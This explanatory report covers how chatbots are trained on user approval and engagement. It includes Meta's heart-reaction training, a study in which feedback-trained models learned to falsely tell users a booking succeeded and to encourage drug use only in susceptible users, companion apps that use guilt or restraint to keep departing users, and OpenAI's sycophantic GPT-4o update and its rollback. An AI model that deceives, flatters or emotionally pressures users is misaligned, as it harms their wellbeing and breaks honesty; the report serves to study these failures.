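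Nie and colleagues describe the service as a place for "entertainment, social connections and well-being", but they don't measure wellbeing or report anything about loneliness, dependence or regret. Their evidence that people benefit is that people used the characters more. But in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendlier chatbots were more engaging without leaving anyone measurably better off.

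Developers can reply that usage is a fair stand-in for benefit. *SAGE* (2026) makes this case for Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. Ash's developers generate variants of the system prompt, test them on users and favour those that bring more people back the next day. They argue that many users won't fill in clinical questionnaires, that people who use Ash more show greater improvement in depression, and that a chatbot can't help someone who has stopped using it.

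The last point is true, but the link between use and improvement doesn't show that raising next-day retention helps anyone, because people who are recovering may find it easier to keep up a routine. Slingshot could test its assumption by giving the questionnaire to a sample of users and checking whether the prompts with the highest retention also reduce symptoms more.

### What a chatbot can learn from approval

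*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its general assistant, Meta AI, using the heart reactions that users can give to responses. Meta had reason to be wary of these reactions, because people give hearts to only about one message in a thousand, mostly cheerful ones and those that end a conversation. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

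In a live A/B test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. Its tone became more positive and "bubbly", with more exclamation marks, and the increase was greatest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A version with a third of that weight received about 10% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by only 4%. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes gave justified refusals low scores.

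The training also had the unintended effect of making the chatbot say things like "bye, sending love!" in the middle of conversations. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart, and the share of responses containing the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. One user who typed gibberish received a new farewell after every message. The versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Rewarding hearts had thus taught the chatbot to end conversations, unlike BlenderBot, which had become provocative when rewarded for replies.

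Training a chatbot on user feedback can teach it to lie to users or encourage them to do harmful things. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other models. In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved when the chatbot supported them, so it learned to encourage them.

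The researchers then made only 2% of users reward this kind of encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and encouraged only them, giving everyone else sensible advice. Such behaviour would barely affect an average over all users, and the trained models scored no worse than the originals on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Two remedies worked only in part. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and started talking people out of the trip.

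No real people took part, and susceptible users were often explicitly described as gullible, although the effect didn't depend on that wording. The study shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but it doesn't show that any chatbot on sale behaves this way. It does support Meta's decision to rely mainly on annotators. As Williams and colleagues point out, a chatbot usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can't learn to exploit one person's weaknesses. It can still learn what pleases annotators in general.

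### Companions that resist a goodbye

A user who says goodbye wants to leave, but keeping them in the chat raises engagement. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond to goodbyes. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, and repeated this 200 times on each of six apps.

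On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used guilt, curiosity or some other pressure to keep the user in the conversation. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, never did this. Including it lowers the average to about 31%.

These figures cover a wide range of behaviour. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" A human friend might say the same without being called manipulative. "I exist solely for you" is harder to excuse, as is a character who grabs the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going." About 13% of the manipulative replies involved this kind of restraint.

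To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative ones, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to 10 more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and said how likely they would be to stop using the app.

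| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

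All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the plain farewell did. De Freitas and colleagues report that the number of messages rose by up to 14 times, but people who got a plain farewell sent almost none. The most effective tactic added three or four messages and about 80 seconds.

People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 adults, the promise of "one more thing" made people more curious than a plain farewell did, but it didn't make them expect to enjoy the conversation more. Anger explained some of the extra messages after the other tactics, because people wrote back to object.

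Others kept writing only to be polite. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of these the person repeated that they were leaving. One participant, whose companion chatbot had just written that it grabbed them by the arm, offered to come back after eight that evening.

The participants were paid and had never talked to the companion before, so they had little reason to leave quickly and no relationship to protect. Someone who has talked to the same character for a year might find it much harder to leave, or might have learned to ignore the pleading. The experiments don't show which is true. They do suggest that a company would lose few users by using the most effective tactic, appealing to curiosity. People wanted to quit the app when the companion was clingy or tried to stop them from leaving, but not when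 it made them curious, though these people were only imagining themselves as users.

### Did anyone design these replies?

It isn't publicly known whether staff wrote instructions for such replies or the chatbots learned them. De Freitas and colleagues list training for engagement, developers' prompts and side effects of fine-tuning as possible causes.

Chatbots can pick up similar habits without instructions, as Meta AI did with its farewells. Rewarding replies raised the share of BlenderBot's responses that asked for information from 32.5% to 47.5%, and also made it more quarrelsome. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of companion apps describe companions that ended turn after turn with another question. One told a student leaving for school that it wanted to hear that night how everything had gone. Training on replies could produce this behavior without any instruction to ask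 questions.

A chatbot's habit can grow even when the reward model doesn't favour it. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from their reward model, but the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per response during training because it copied the style of the conversations it was continuing.

Clinging goodbyes may also come from the characters' fictional roles. On several of these apps, users write the characters, and the researchers picked popular ones at random. A character written as a jealous vampire, for example, may beg his lover to stay only because it fits his description. Chai's low rate is also weak evidence against the idea that training for engagement always produces clinging goodbyes, since Chai had openly pursued engagement for years. But its models may have changed a good deal since 2023.

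Some pressure on departing users is certainly deliberate. Character.AI's account-deletion screen, which appealed to the love users would lose, was part of the app's interface rather than text generated by a chatbot. To find out whether the pressure in chatbots' replies is also deliberate, an investigator would need to see each app's system prompts and compare its replies to users who say goodbye before and after each stage of training. The companies could do this today, and a company that finds its chatbot pressuring users to stay and leaves this unchanged is responsible for it, whatever the cause.

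## What did OpenAI do when users favoured a sycophantic ChatGPT?

In April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users a new version of GPT-4o, the default model. The company withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much, although it had done better than the old version in the company's own tests. OpenAI explained what happened in a short statement that April and a longer one on 2 May. The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees about this and other decisions.

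### What changed in training

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For each update, engineers tested many small training changes separately and then combined them. They didn't always know how the combination had changed the chatbot's manner. In August 2024, OpenAI announced a version that users tended to prefer, but admitted in its *Model Release Notes* that it couldn't yet describe well how the new version's answers differed.

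The April 2025 update combined changes to the model's use of feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that each change looked useful on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 4 and 9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 7.6 to 6.3. If its weight falls to 60% and the scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

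OpenAI didn't publish the real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It was less sure about memory, which had made sycophancy worse in some cases but not, as far as it could tell, in general. In a study by Penn State and MIT, storing a short profile of the user made models more agreeable than anything else the researchers tried, which gives more reason to suspect memory.

### Good test results and uneasy testers

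The new version did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause, and none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, which it calls a "vibe check". Some said this one felt slightly off. The update's figures were good, and the company chose to launch it despite their concerns. It later called this the wrong decision.

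*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that staff called the winning candidate HH. Four employees said users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH felt off because it did too much to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The article names none of these people.

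OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. It acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The two accounts could both be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal review. But they suggest different failings, either misjudging a vague warning that the model felt odd or overruling specialists who had identified the problem.

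The four employees' claim about daily visits suggests that HH did bring people back, whereas Cheng and colleagues could show only that people said they would return to a flattering chatbot. However, HH's memory and its scientific and coding skills had also changed, and any of these changes could have made it more useful. OpenAI's statements don't include return rates, so we can't tell how large the difference was or how much of it came from flattery.

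### The withdrawal

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Complaints started at once. When one user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The public disliked a model that the test group had liked, partly because most people in an A/B test judge one answer at a time, and a single compliment on a business plan is easy to enjoy. Once millions of people were using the model and posting its replies, they could see that it praised everyone's plans. The complaints also came from the most vocal users, who may have been a minority, and an average rating can rise even if some people come to detest the product.

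In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In its second, it also promised to test for sycophancy before launch and to treat personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

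According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rollback restored GG, a version from late March with improvements in mathematics, science and coding that OpenAI didn't want to lose. But Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had just said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. GG was one of them, so the rollback didn't return users to a candid chatbot. The release notes list no further change to GPT-4o's personality before GPT-5 replaced it in August.

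The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show what GG contributed, for the same reasons that chat logs from troubled users can't. But they do mean that removing HH after a few days fixed only the most obvious part of the problem.

### GPT-5 arrives and GPT-4o comes back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed the menu people had used to choose older models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit published in April 2026, confirmed that GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and more willing to challenge delusions.

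ChatGPT's Reddit forum filled with complaints. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some people had lost a model they had built their work around, while others missed a personality. In one post with 10,000 upvotes, a user praised GPT-4o's warmth and said it had helped them through anxiety and depression. Several users announced that they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how many did.

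Within a day, OpenAI agreed to let ChatGPT Plus subscribers keep using GPT-4o. Altman announced this in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 August, and said the company would watch usage when deciding how long to offer the model.

This was a poor test of whether people wanted sycophancy. According to the same post, the system that chose between versions of GPT-5 broke on launch day, which made the new model seem "way dumber". Users had also lost their choice of model without warning. Someone who wanted GPT-4o back might have missed its flattery, its help with fiction or a tool that had worked the day before.

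OpenAI then adjusted GPT-5 itself. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the company's announcement, which said that people had found the model too formal, that it would now add touches such as "Good question", and that internal tests had shown no rise in sycophancy. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that OpenAI hadn't explained how praising a user's question differs from flattery. Such praise is ordinary courtesy if ChatGPT gives it only when the question is good, but mild flattery if everyone gets it.

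### What OpenAI says it is aiming for

Three days before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that less time in the app is often a good sign. ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions that day. OpenAI also wrote that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because a return shows that ChatGPT was useful.

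A company that doesn't measure time spent has no reason to use some of the cruder ways of raising engagement, such as making its chatbot plead when someone says goodbye. But daily return is the measure on which HH had done so well, according to the four employees.

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. He said this was controversial among colleagues, who were used to judging their work by how impressive the research was.

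In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. He wrote that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, Altman said that OpenAI had managed to mitigate the serious mental health problems. The company also offered a choice of personalities and promised erotic conversation for adults.

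Hannah Wong, OpenAI's spokeswoman, told the Times that the company builds ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach their goals". She repeated that OpenAI tracks return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The article doesn't report that OpenAI denied the memo or the target.

Staff could meet a target for daily users without bringing back flattery, for example through faster answers or better search. But this target is troubling because it reportedly came with a diagnosis that people weren't connecting with the safer chatbot, and the obvious remedy for that is to undo some of what made it safer.

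Even so, OpenAI was adding safeguards that autumn. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 to recognise distress better. OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* describes new tests for unhealthy emotional reliance and for mental health. Later that month, the company added a section on supporting users' ties to other people to its published rules for its models. Growth and safety staff were apparently adjusting the same chatbot in the same few weeks.

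### Who still used GPT-4o?

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Business and education customers could keep using it in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, and developers could still build on it.

The 0.1% share would have been larger if every user could have chosen GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) points out that OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could select it. Subscribers also had to pick it from a menu because it was no longer the default. OpenAI gave no absolute number. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and 0.1% of that is 800,000 people, though fewer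 people use ChatGPT on any one day.

OpenAI says the figure is low because newer models had met the demand. It says the August complaints directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The low figure could therefore mean that few people had ever cared much about GPT-4o, or that many had but found enough of what they liked in its successors.

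Users who stayed may not always have been talking to GPT-4o. From October 2025, when someone using a model of that type showed signs of acute distress, OpenAI switched that part of the conversation to GPT-5, a change the most dependent users would have noticed most.

### Has sycophancy fallen?

ChatGPT is less sycophantic than it was in the spring of 2025. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* reproduces OpenAI's own offline test, on which a lower score is better. GPT-4o scored 14.5, the main GPT-5 model scored 5.2, and the version that reasons before answering scored 4, a fall of about two-thirds from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

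Outside researchers found a change in the same direction. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. In the ordinary chat interface, ChatGPT-5 flattered users less and reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o, though it still did substantial harm. The results were very different when the researchers tested the same models through the developer interface, which almost everyone uses for testing. Most published scores may therefore not reflect how the chatbot behaves for most of the public.

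Some older sycophancy tests have become too easy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested, among other things, whether models accept a false premise or retract a right answer under pressure. GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in 0% of the time in nearly every case. Social sycophancy persisted, however. Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning in the standard way, accepted the poster's framing half the time on ten Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Ten posts are very few, but they suggest that a model can resist pressure on factual questions and still be too ready to take a user's side in a personal conflict.

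Models also differ in how well they hold out. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) asked four of them about a measure in dementia care that involved deceiving the patient, using five versions of the prompt. It scored each answer from 0 to 7 for how well it covered the risks and alternatives:

| Model | First prompt | Prompt with most pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
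| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Large | 6.0 | 0.2 |

GPT-5 did best, but its score still fell by almost half. Newer models are not always less sycophantic than the ones they replace. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in version 2.0 to 1.83 in version 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in version 3.0.

Sycophancy shows little sign of declining across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend since 2024 in 102 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which powered the leading consumer chatbots in September 2026. Making three of the models reason for longer made no consistent difference.

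Stanford researchers got a less encouraging result when they retested 50 known quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026) reports in the Russian magazine TechInsider that nearly half had practically vanished, but three had grown stronger, including the tendency to agree with users. This needn't contradict Conlon and Schwardmann, who counted arguments in replies about economic decisions.

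On balance, OpenAI has removed GPT-4o's excessive sycophancy, and leading models rarely back down on simple facts. But there is no good evidence that chatbots in general have become less likely to side with users.

### A mistake, or a pull that will recur?

On one reading, OpenAI made a measurement error and fixed it. It gave a noisy signal too much weight, had no test for sycophancy, and withdrew the model within days even though its usage figures looked good. Willison, who had found OpenAI's first statement thin, likened the second to a good engineering report on an outage. OpenAI has also withdrawn models for other reasons. In June 2025 it rolled back a version of o4-mini less than a week after release because automated monitoring had flagged more of its content. It eventually retired GPT-4o despite objections from paying users.

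The other reading is that the cause of the error remains. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". On this view, a company that chooses updates partly by user approval and return visits will keep choosing flattering ones whenever flattery raises either measure.

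OpenAI's actions after April support this reading more than its statements do. It removed HH, which people mocked, but kept GG, which drew fewer complaints even though OpenAI's chief executive had also called it sycophantic. When users objected that GPT-5 was cold, the company acted within a day. Its quick responses to complaints about both flattery and coldness suggest that it responds to vocal users, and people who enjoy being flattered don't complain about it.

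A smaller case followed in 2026, though nobody seems to have been hurt. On 3 March OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, which it said had fewer caveats and conversational dead ends and directly reflected user feedback. Only thirteen days later it cut back on the model's "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". This phrasing resembles the "one more thing" that kept people chatting longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments on goodbyes. OpenAI didn't explain in the release notes where it came from, but training on user feedback is a plausible source.

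Other developers, with different products and business models, have also ended up with chatbots that give way to users. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 models from five families at different stages of training. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every model with further training did. When the user named an alternative, most of those further-trained models abandoned firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

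But a recurring pull toward flattery needn't make chatbots ever more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for more sycophancy than chatbots already show, and HH drew ridicule once everyone had it. More likely, chatbots will stay about as agreeable as most people will tolerate, with occasional overshoots that companies correct when users notice. The April 2025 update was a mistake in that OpenAI overshot, but users' approval had also helped set the level of sycophancy it returned to.

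OpenAI could show that its process has changed by publishing a case where it withheld a model that won the A/B test but failed the sycophancy test, and by reporting how many daily visits it gave up as a result.

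## Why have some companies offered sexual chatbots while others held back?

In October 2025, while its staff were under pressure to raise daily use, OpenAI promised that adults would soon be able to write erotica with ChatGPT. By December 2026 it had not released the feature. xAI had launched a sexualised companion three months before OpenAI's promise. Meta let its AI characters flirt, and tightened its rules for minors only after Reuters exposed them. Anthropic and Google kept their bans on sexual content. All five companies could see the demand, so what each stood to lose explains their different choices better than demand does.

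### OpenAI's promise to adults

Sam Altman announced the plan on X and scheduled it for December 2025. He presented it as one example of giving adults more freedom (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*). When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He compared the policy to film age ratings (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). ChatGPT would still refuse to help anyone harm others and treat people in a mental health crisis differently.

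Two months earlier, in August, Altman had told a podcast that OpenAI could do things that would "juice growth or revenue" but conflict with its long-term goals, and that he was proud it hadn't given ChatGPT a "sex bot avatar". He could consistently hold that view and still allow written erotica, which isn't an avatar. But the remark shows that he expected sexual products to bring in users or money.

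The change was also smaller than the headlines suggested. OpenAI had already relaxed its published rules in February 2025 to allow written erotica in appropriate contexts. The new mode would have produced only text, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nolan that OpenAI had seen "a strong demand signal from users" and was publicly telling them it had heard them. Some of those users were mourning GPT-4o, and almost six thousand people had signed a petition to keep it. If Ji is right, OpenAI was offering erotica partly to people who had complained about losing a companion, who are also the people most likely to become attached to its replacement.

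### Why OpenAI shelved it

Futurism writes that Altman's promise reportedly surprised many of his staff and executives. In January 2026, OpenAI briefed its advisory council on wellbeing and AI, whose members it had chosen. The council unanimously opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The members argued that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that minors would find ways past any age check. One member said OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach", pointing to people who had killed themselves after growing attached to ChatGPT.

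OpenAI had planned to estimate each user's age from their behaviour and, when the estimate was uncertain, to treat the user as a minor until they proved otherwise. At one point the system mistook about 12% of minors for adults, Engadget reports, citing the Journal. About 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT each week, so the same error rate would have misclassified about 12 million as adults. Many would never have asked for erotica, but those who wanted it had a reason to pass as adults. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

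Requiring more certainty that a user is an adult would let fewer teenagers through but wrongly stop more adults. If the system estimated the probability that each account belongs to an adult, and OpenAI unlocked erotica at 80%, a teenager who asks about mortgages and logs in at midnight might pass. At 99%, few teenagers would pass, but far more adults would have to show identification before a conversation they particularly want to keep private. If 900 million adults used ChatGPT and the stricter setting wrongly stopped 5% of them, 45 million people would have to show identification or go without erotica.

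The models were also hard to retrain. OpenAI had built them to avoid sexual content, and engineers had difficulty making them produce it reliably, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). When the engineers trained on data that included sexual material, the models also wrote about illegal acts, and these outputs were hard to filter out. The illegal content likely appeared because training a model to refuse sexual requests teaches it to avoid the whole subject, so undoing that training also brings back the parts OpenAI never wanted.

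Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". They were more interested in combining ChatGPT with coding tools for businesses. The company also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and had just told investors that these lawsuits were among the main risks to its business.

OpenAI first moved the launch of its erotic chat mode from December to the first quarter of 2026. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company postponed it again in March to focus on higher priorities. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely. The company said it first wanted long-term research on the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment, and Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026)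 adds that it cited a lack of hard data on them.

That data had been just as scarce in October, when Altman made the promise, so the shortage can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI also kept working on the project for about two months after its advisers unanimously opposed it. But by late March, the company also had an unsolved training problem, investors who saw little profit in the mode, and more urgent uses for its engineers. That same week, it closed Sora, its video app, which The Next Web says used vast computing resources relative to its revenue. Ethical objections probably carried more weight once the commercial case looked poor.

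In January, during the dispute over adult mode, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who had opposed the mode. A male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. TechSpot reports that the dismissal was unrelated to any concerns she had raised. No public evidence contradicts this, so the case is weak evidence about how OpenAI treats dissent.

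ChatGPT has not become more permissive about sexual content since then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the models it introduced in August, describes an extra filter meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users of any age. In September the adult-content mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and OpenAI has not announced one since.

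### xAI and Meta

xAI had no such hesitation. In July 2025 it added companions to its Grok app, among them Ani, an animated character whom Nolan describes as highly sexualised. Talking to Ani raised an affection score, and a higher score unlocked more revealing behaviour. A month later xAI gave its image and video generator a "spicy" setting. Sexual material came to account for much of Grok's traffic, if the former employees' estimate is right.

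Ani's affection score matters more than its explicit content. Unlike readers of an erotic novel, who can open it at any page, Ani's users had to keep coming back and being attentive to get the sexual content. The design tied sexual reward to engagement and a show of love, the combination that OpenAI's advisers later warned about.

Meta's case concerned romance more than explicit sex. In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal rulebook for staff and contractors on what Meta's chatbots were allowed to say. It permitted romantic conversation with minors but barred the chatbots from describing sexual acts to them. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the passages permitting romantic conversation with minors were errors that contradicted its policies.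 It removed them after Reuters asked about them.

Within weeks, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version. Adults could still role-play romance with the characters.

Reuters also reported, citing two people, that Mark Zuckerberg had complained to managers that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Those chatbots included the characters that Nie and colleagues were then training, over successive versions, to hold people's attention. The company changed its rules for minors only after a leak and public anger. A/B tests would never have exposed the problem with those rules, because a teenager who enjoys a flirtatious character counts as an active user.

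### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 forbids using Claude for sexually explicit content, including erotic chat. Google's generative AI policy, updated in December 2024, prohibits material made for pornography or sexual gratification, though Google may allow exceptions for education, science and art.

The bans are similar, but the companies are in different positions. Google offers Gemini to teenagers and schools, so protecting children gives it an obvious reason for caution. Anthropic's consumer terms require users to be at least 18. Although some minors get in anyway, this rule would let Anthropic make Altman's argument more easily than he could. Anthropic has chosen not to, so its reasons must have to do with its customers or its view of what Claude should be.

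### What separates the companies

The companies probably differ most in who their customers are. Claude is used mostly for programming and technology on OpenRouter. A bank that buys an assistant for its staff gains nothing from the assistant's ability to write erotica, and may worry about what employees could make it write. OpenAI sells to both consumers and businesses, which helps explain why it wavered. It promised to allow erotica when it was worried about losing consumers, and withdrew the promise when investors wanted more business sales.

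Companies also differ in how much they need to grow. Suppose five million people would join a service for erotic role-play. They would add 10% to the user base of a company with 50 million users, but only 0.6% to that of a company with 800 million. The smaller company also has less of a reputation to damage. A late entrant such as xAI therefore gains more from a sexual product than an established company does, even if both would attract the same people. The market for sexual AI products may also be growing fast. Nolan cites an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that AI platforms had taken 14.5% of an adult market once dominated by OnlyFans, up from 1.5% a year earlier.

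App stores and payment companies restrict all chatbot companies, so their rules explain less of the difference. Apple bars overtly sexual or pornographic material from its App Store, and Google Play has a similar rule. Card networks impose extra conditions on sellers of adult content, and in July 2025 the game shops Steam and Itch.io removed or hid adult games after payment companies objected. Yet Ani appeared inside an iPhone app that the App Store then rated as suitable for 12-year-olds. A company willing to test the rules can evidently offer some sexual content, and text is harder to police than pictures. But a company that earns most of its income through apps and card payments still risks sudden enforcement.

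Legal risk weighed most visibly on OpenAI. In a case about a user's death, a jury may view the chatbot differently if it had also had sexual conversations with the user, whatever part those conversations played in the death. The investor Mark Cuban argued that there was a commercial risk too, because parents wouldn't trust the age check and would keep their children off ChatGPT altogether. Regulators in Britain and the European Union also opened investigations after xAI's Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people on X in early 2026, though these investigations concern a different harm from consensual sexual text.

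It is hard to tell how much the companies' beliefs matter, because each company's stated principles happen to suit its business. Altman's case is the most informative. His view that adults should decide for themselves was enough to get the product announced, but OpenAI shelved it because of the downsides, even though he has not publicly abandoned that view.

### A ChatGPT that may not call itself a friend

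OpenAI set its strictest limits for teenagers. On 18 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions for users aged 13 to 17. The chatbot must not have romantic or sexual conversations with them, suggest that it has feelings for them or imply that it is conscious, according to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026). Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, said the company had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model.

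OpenAI's restrictions for teenagers cover relationship-seeking as well as sex. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chatbot shouldn't even call itself a friend. Teenagers also get more frequent reminders to take a break, which say that they needn't answer straight away. OpenAI applies these measures automatically to anyone who gives an age under 18 or whom its system judges to be a minor.

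OpenAI began publishing tests of how its models treat under-18s that same month. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, including sexual content and emotional reliance. But *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, reports lower scores for those two models on sexual content and emotional reliance. The lower scores show that a newer model can handle these subjects worse, but they don't measure how often ordinary teenagers get a bad reply, because OpenAI builds the tests from unusually difficult conversations.

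In *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT kept refusing explicit sexual role-play, but it still talked like a friend when testers treated it like a person. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk, partly because of failures involving suicide and self-harm. The institute's funders include makers of some of the products it reviews, though it says it controls its own findings.

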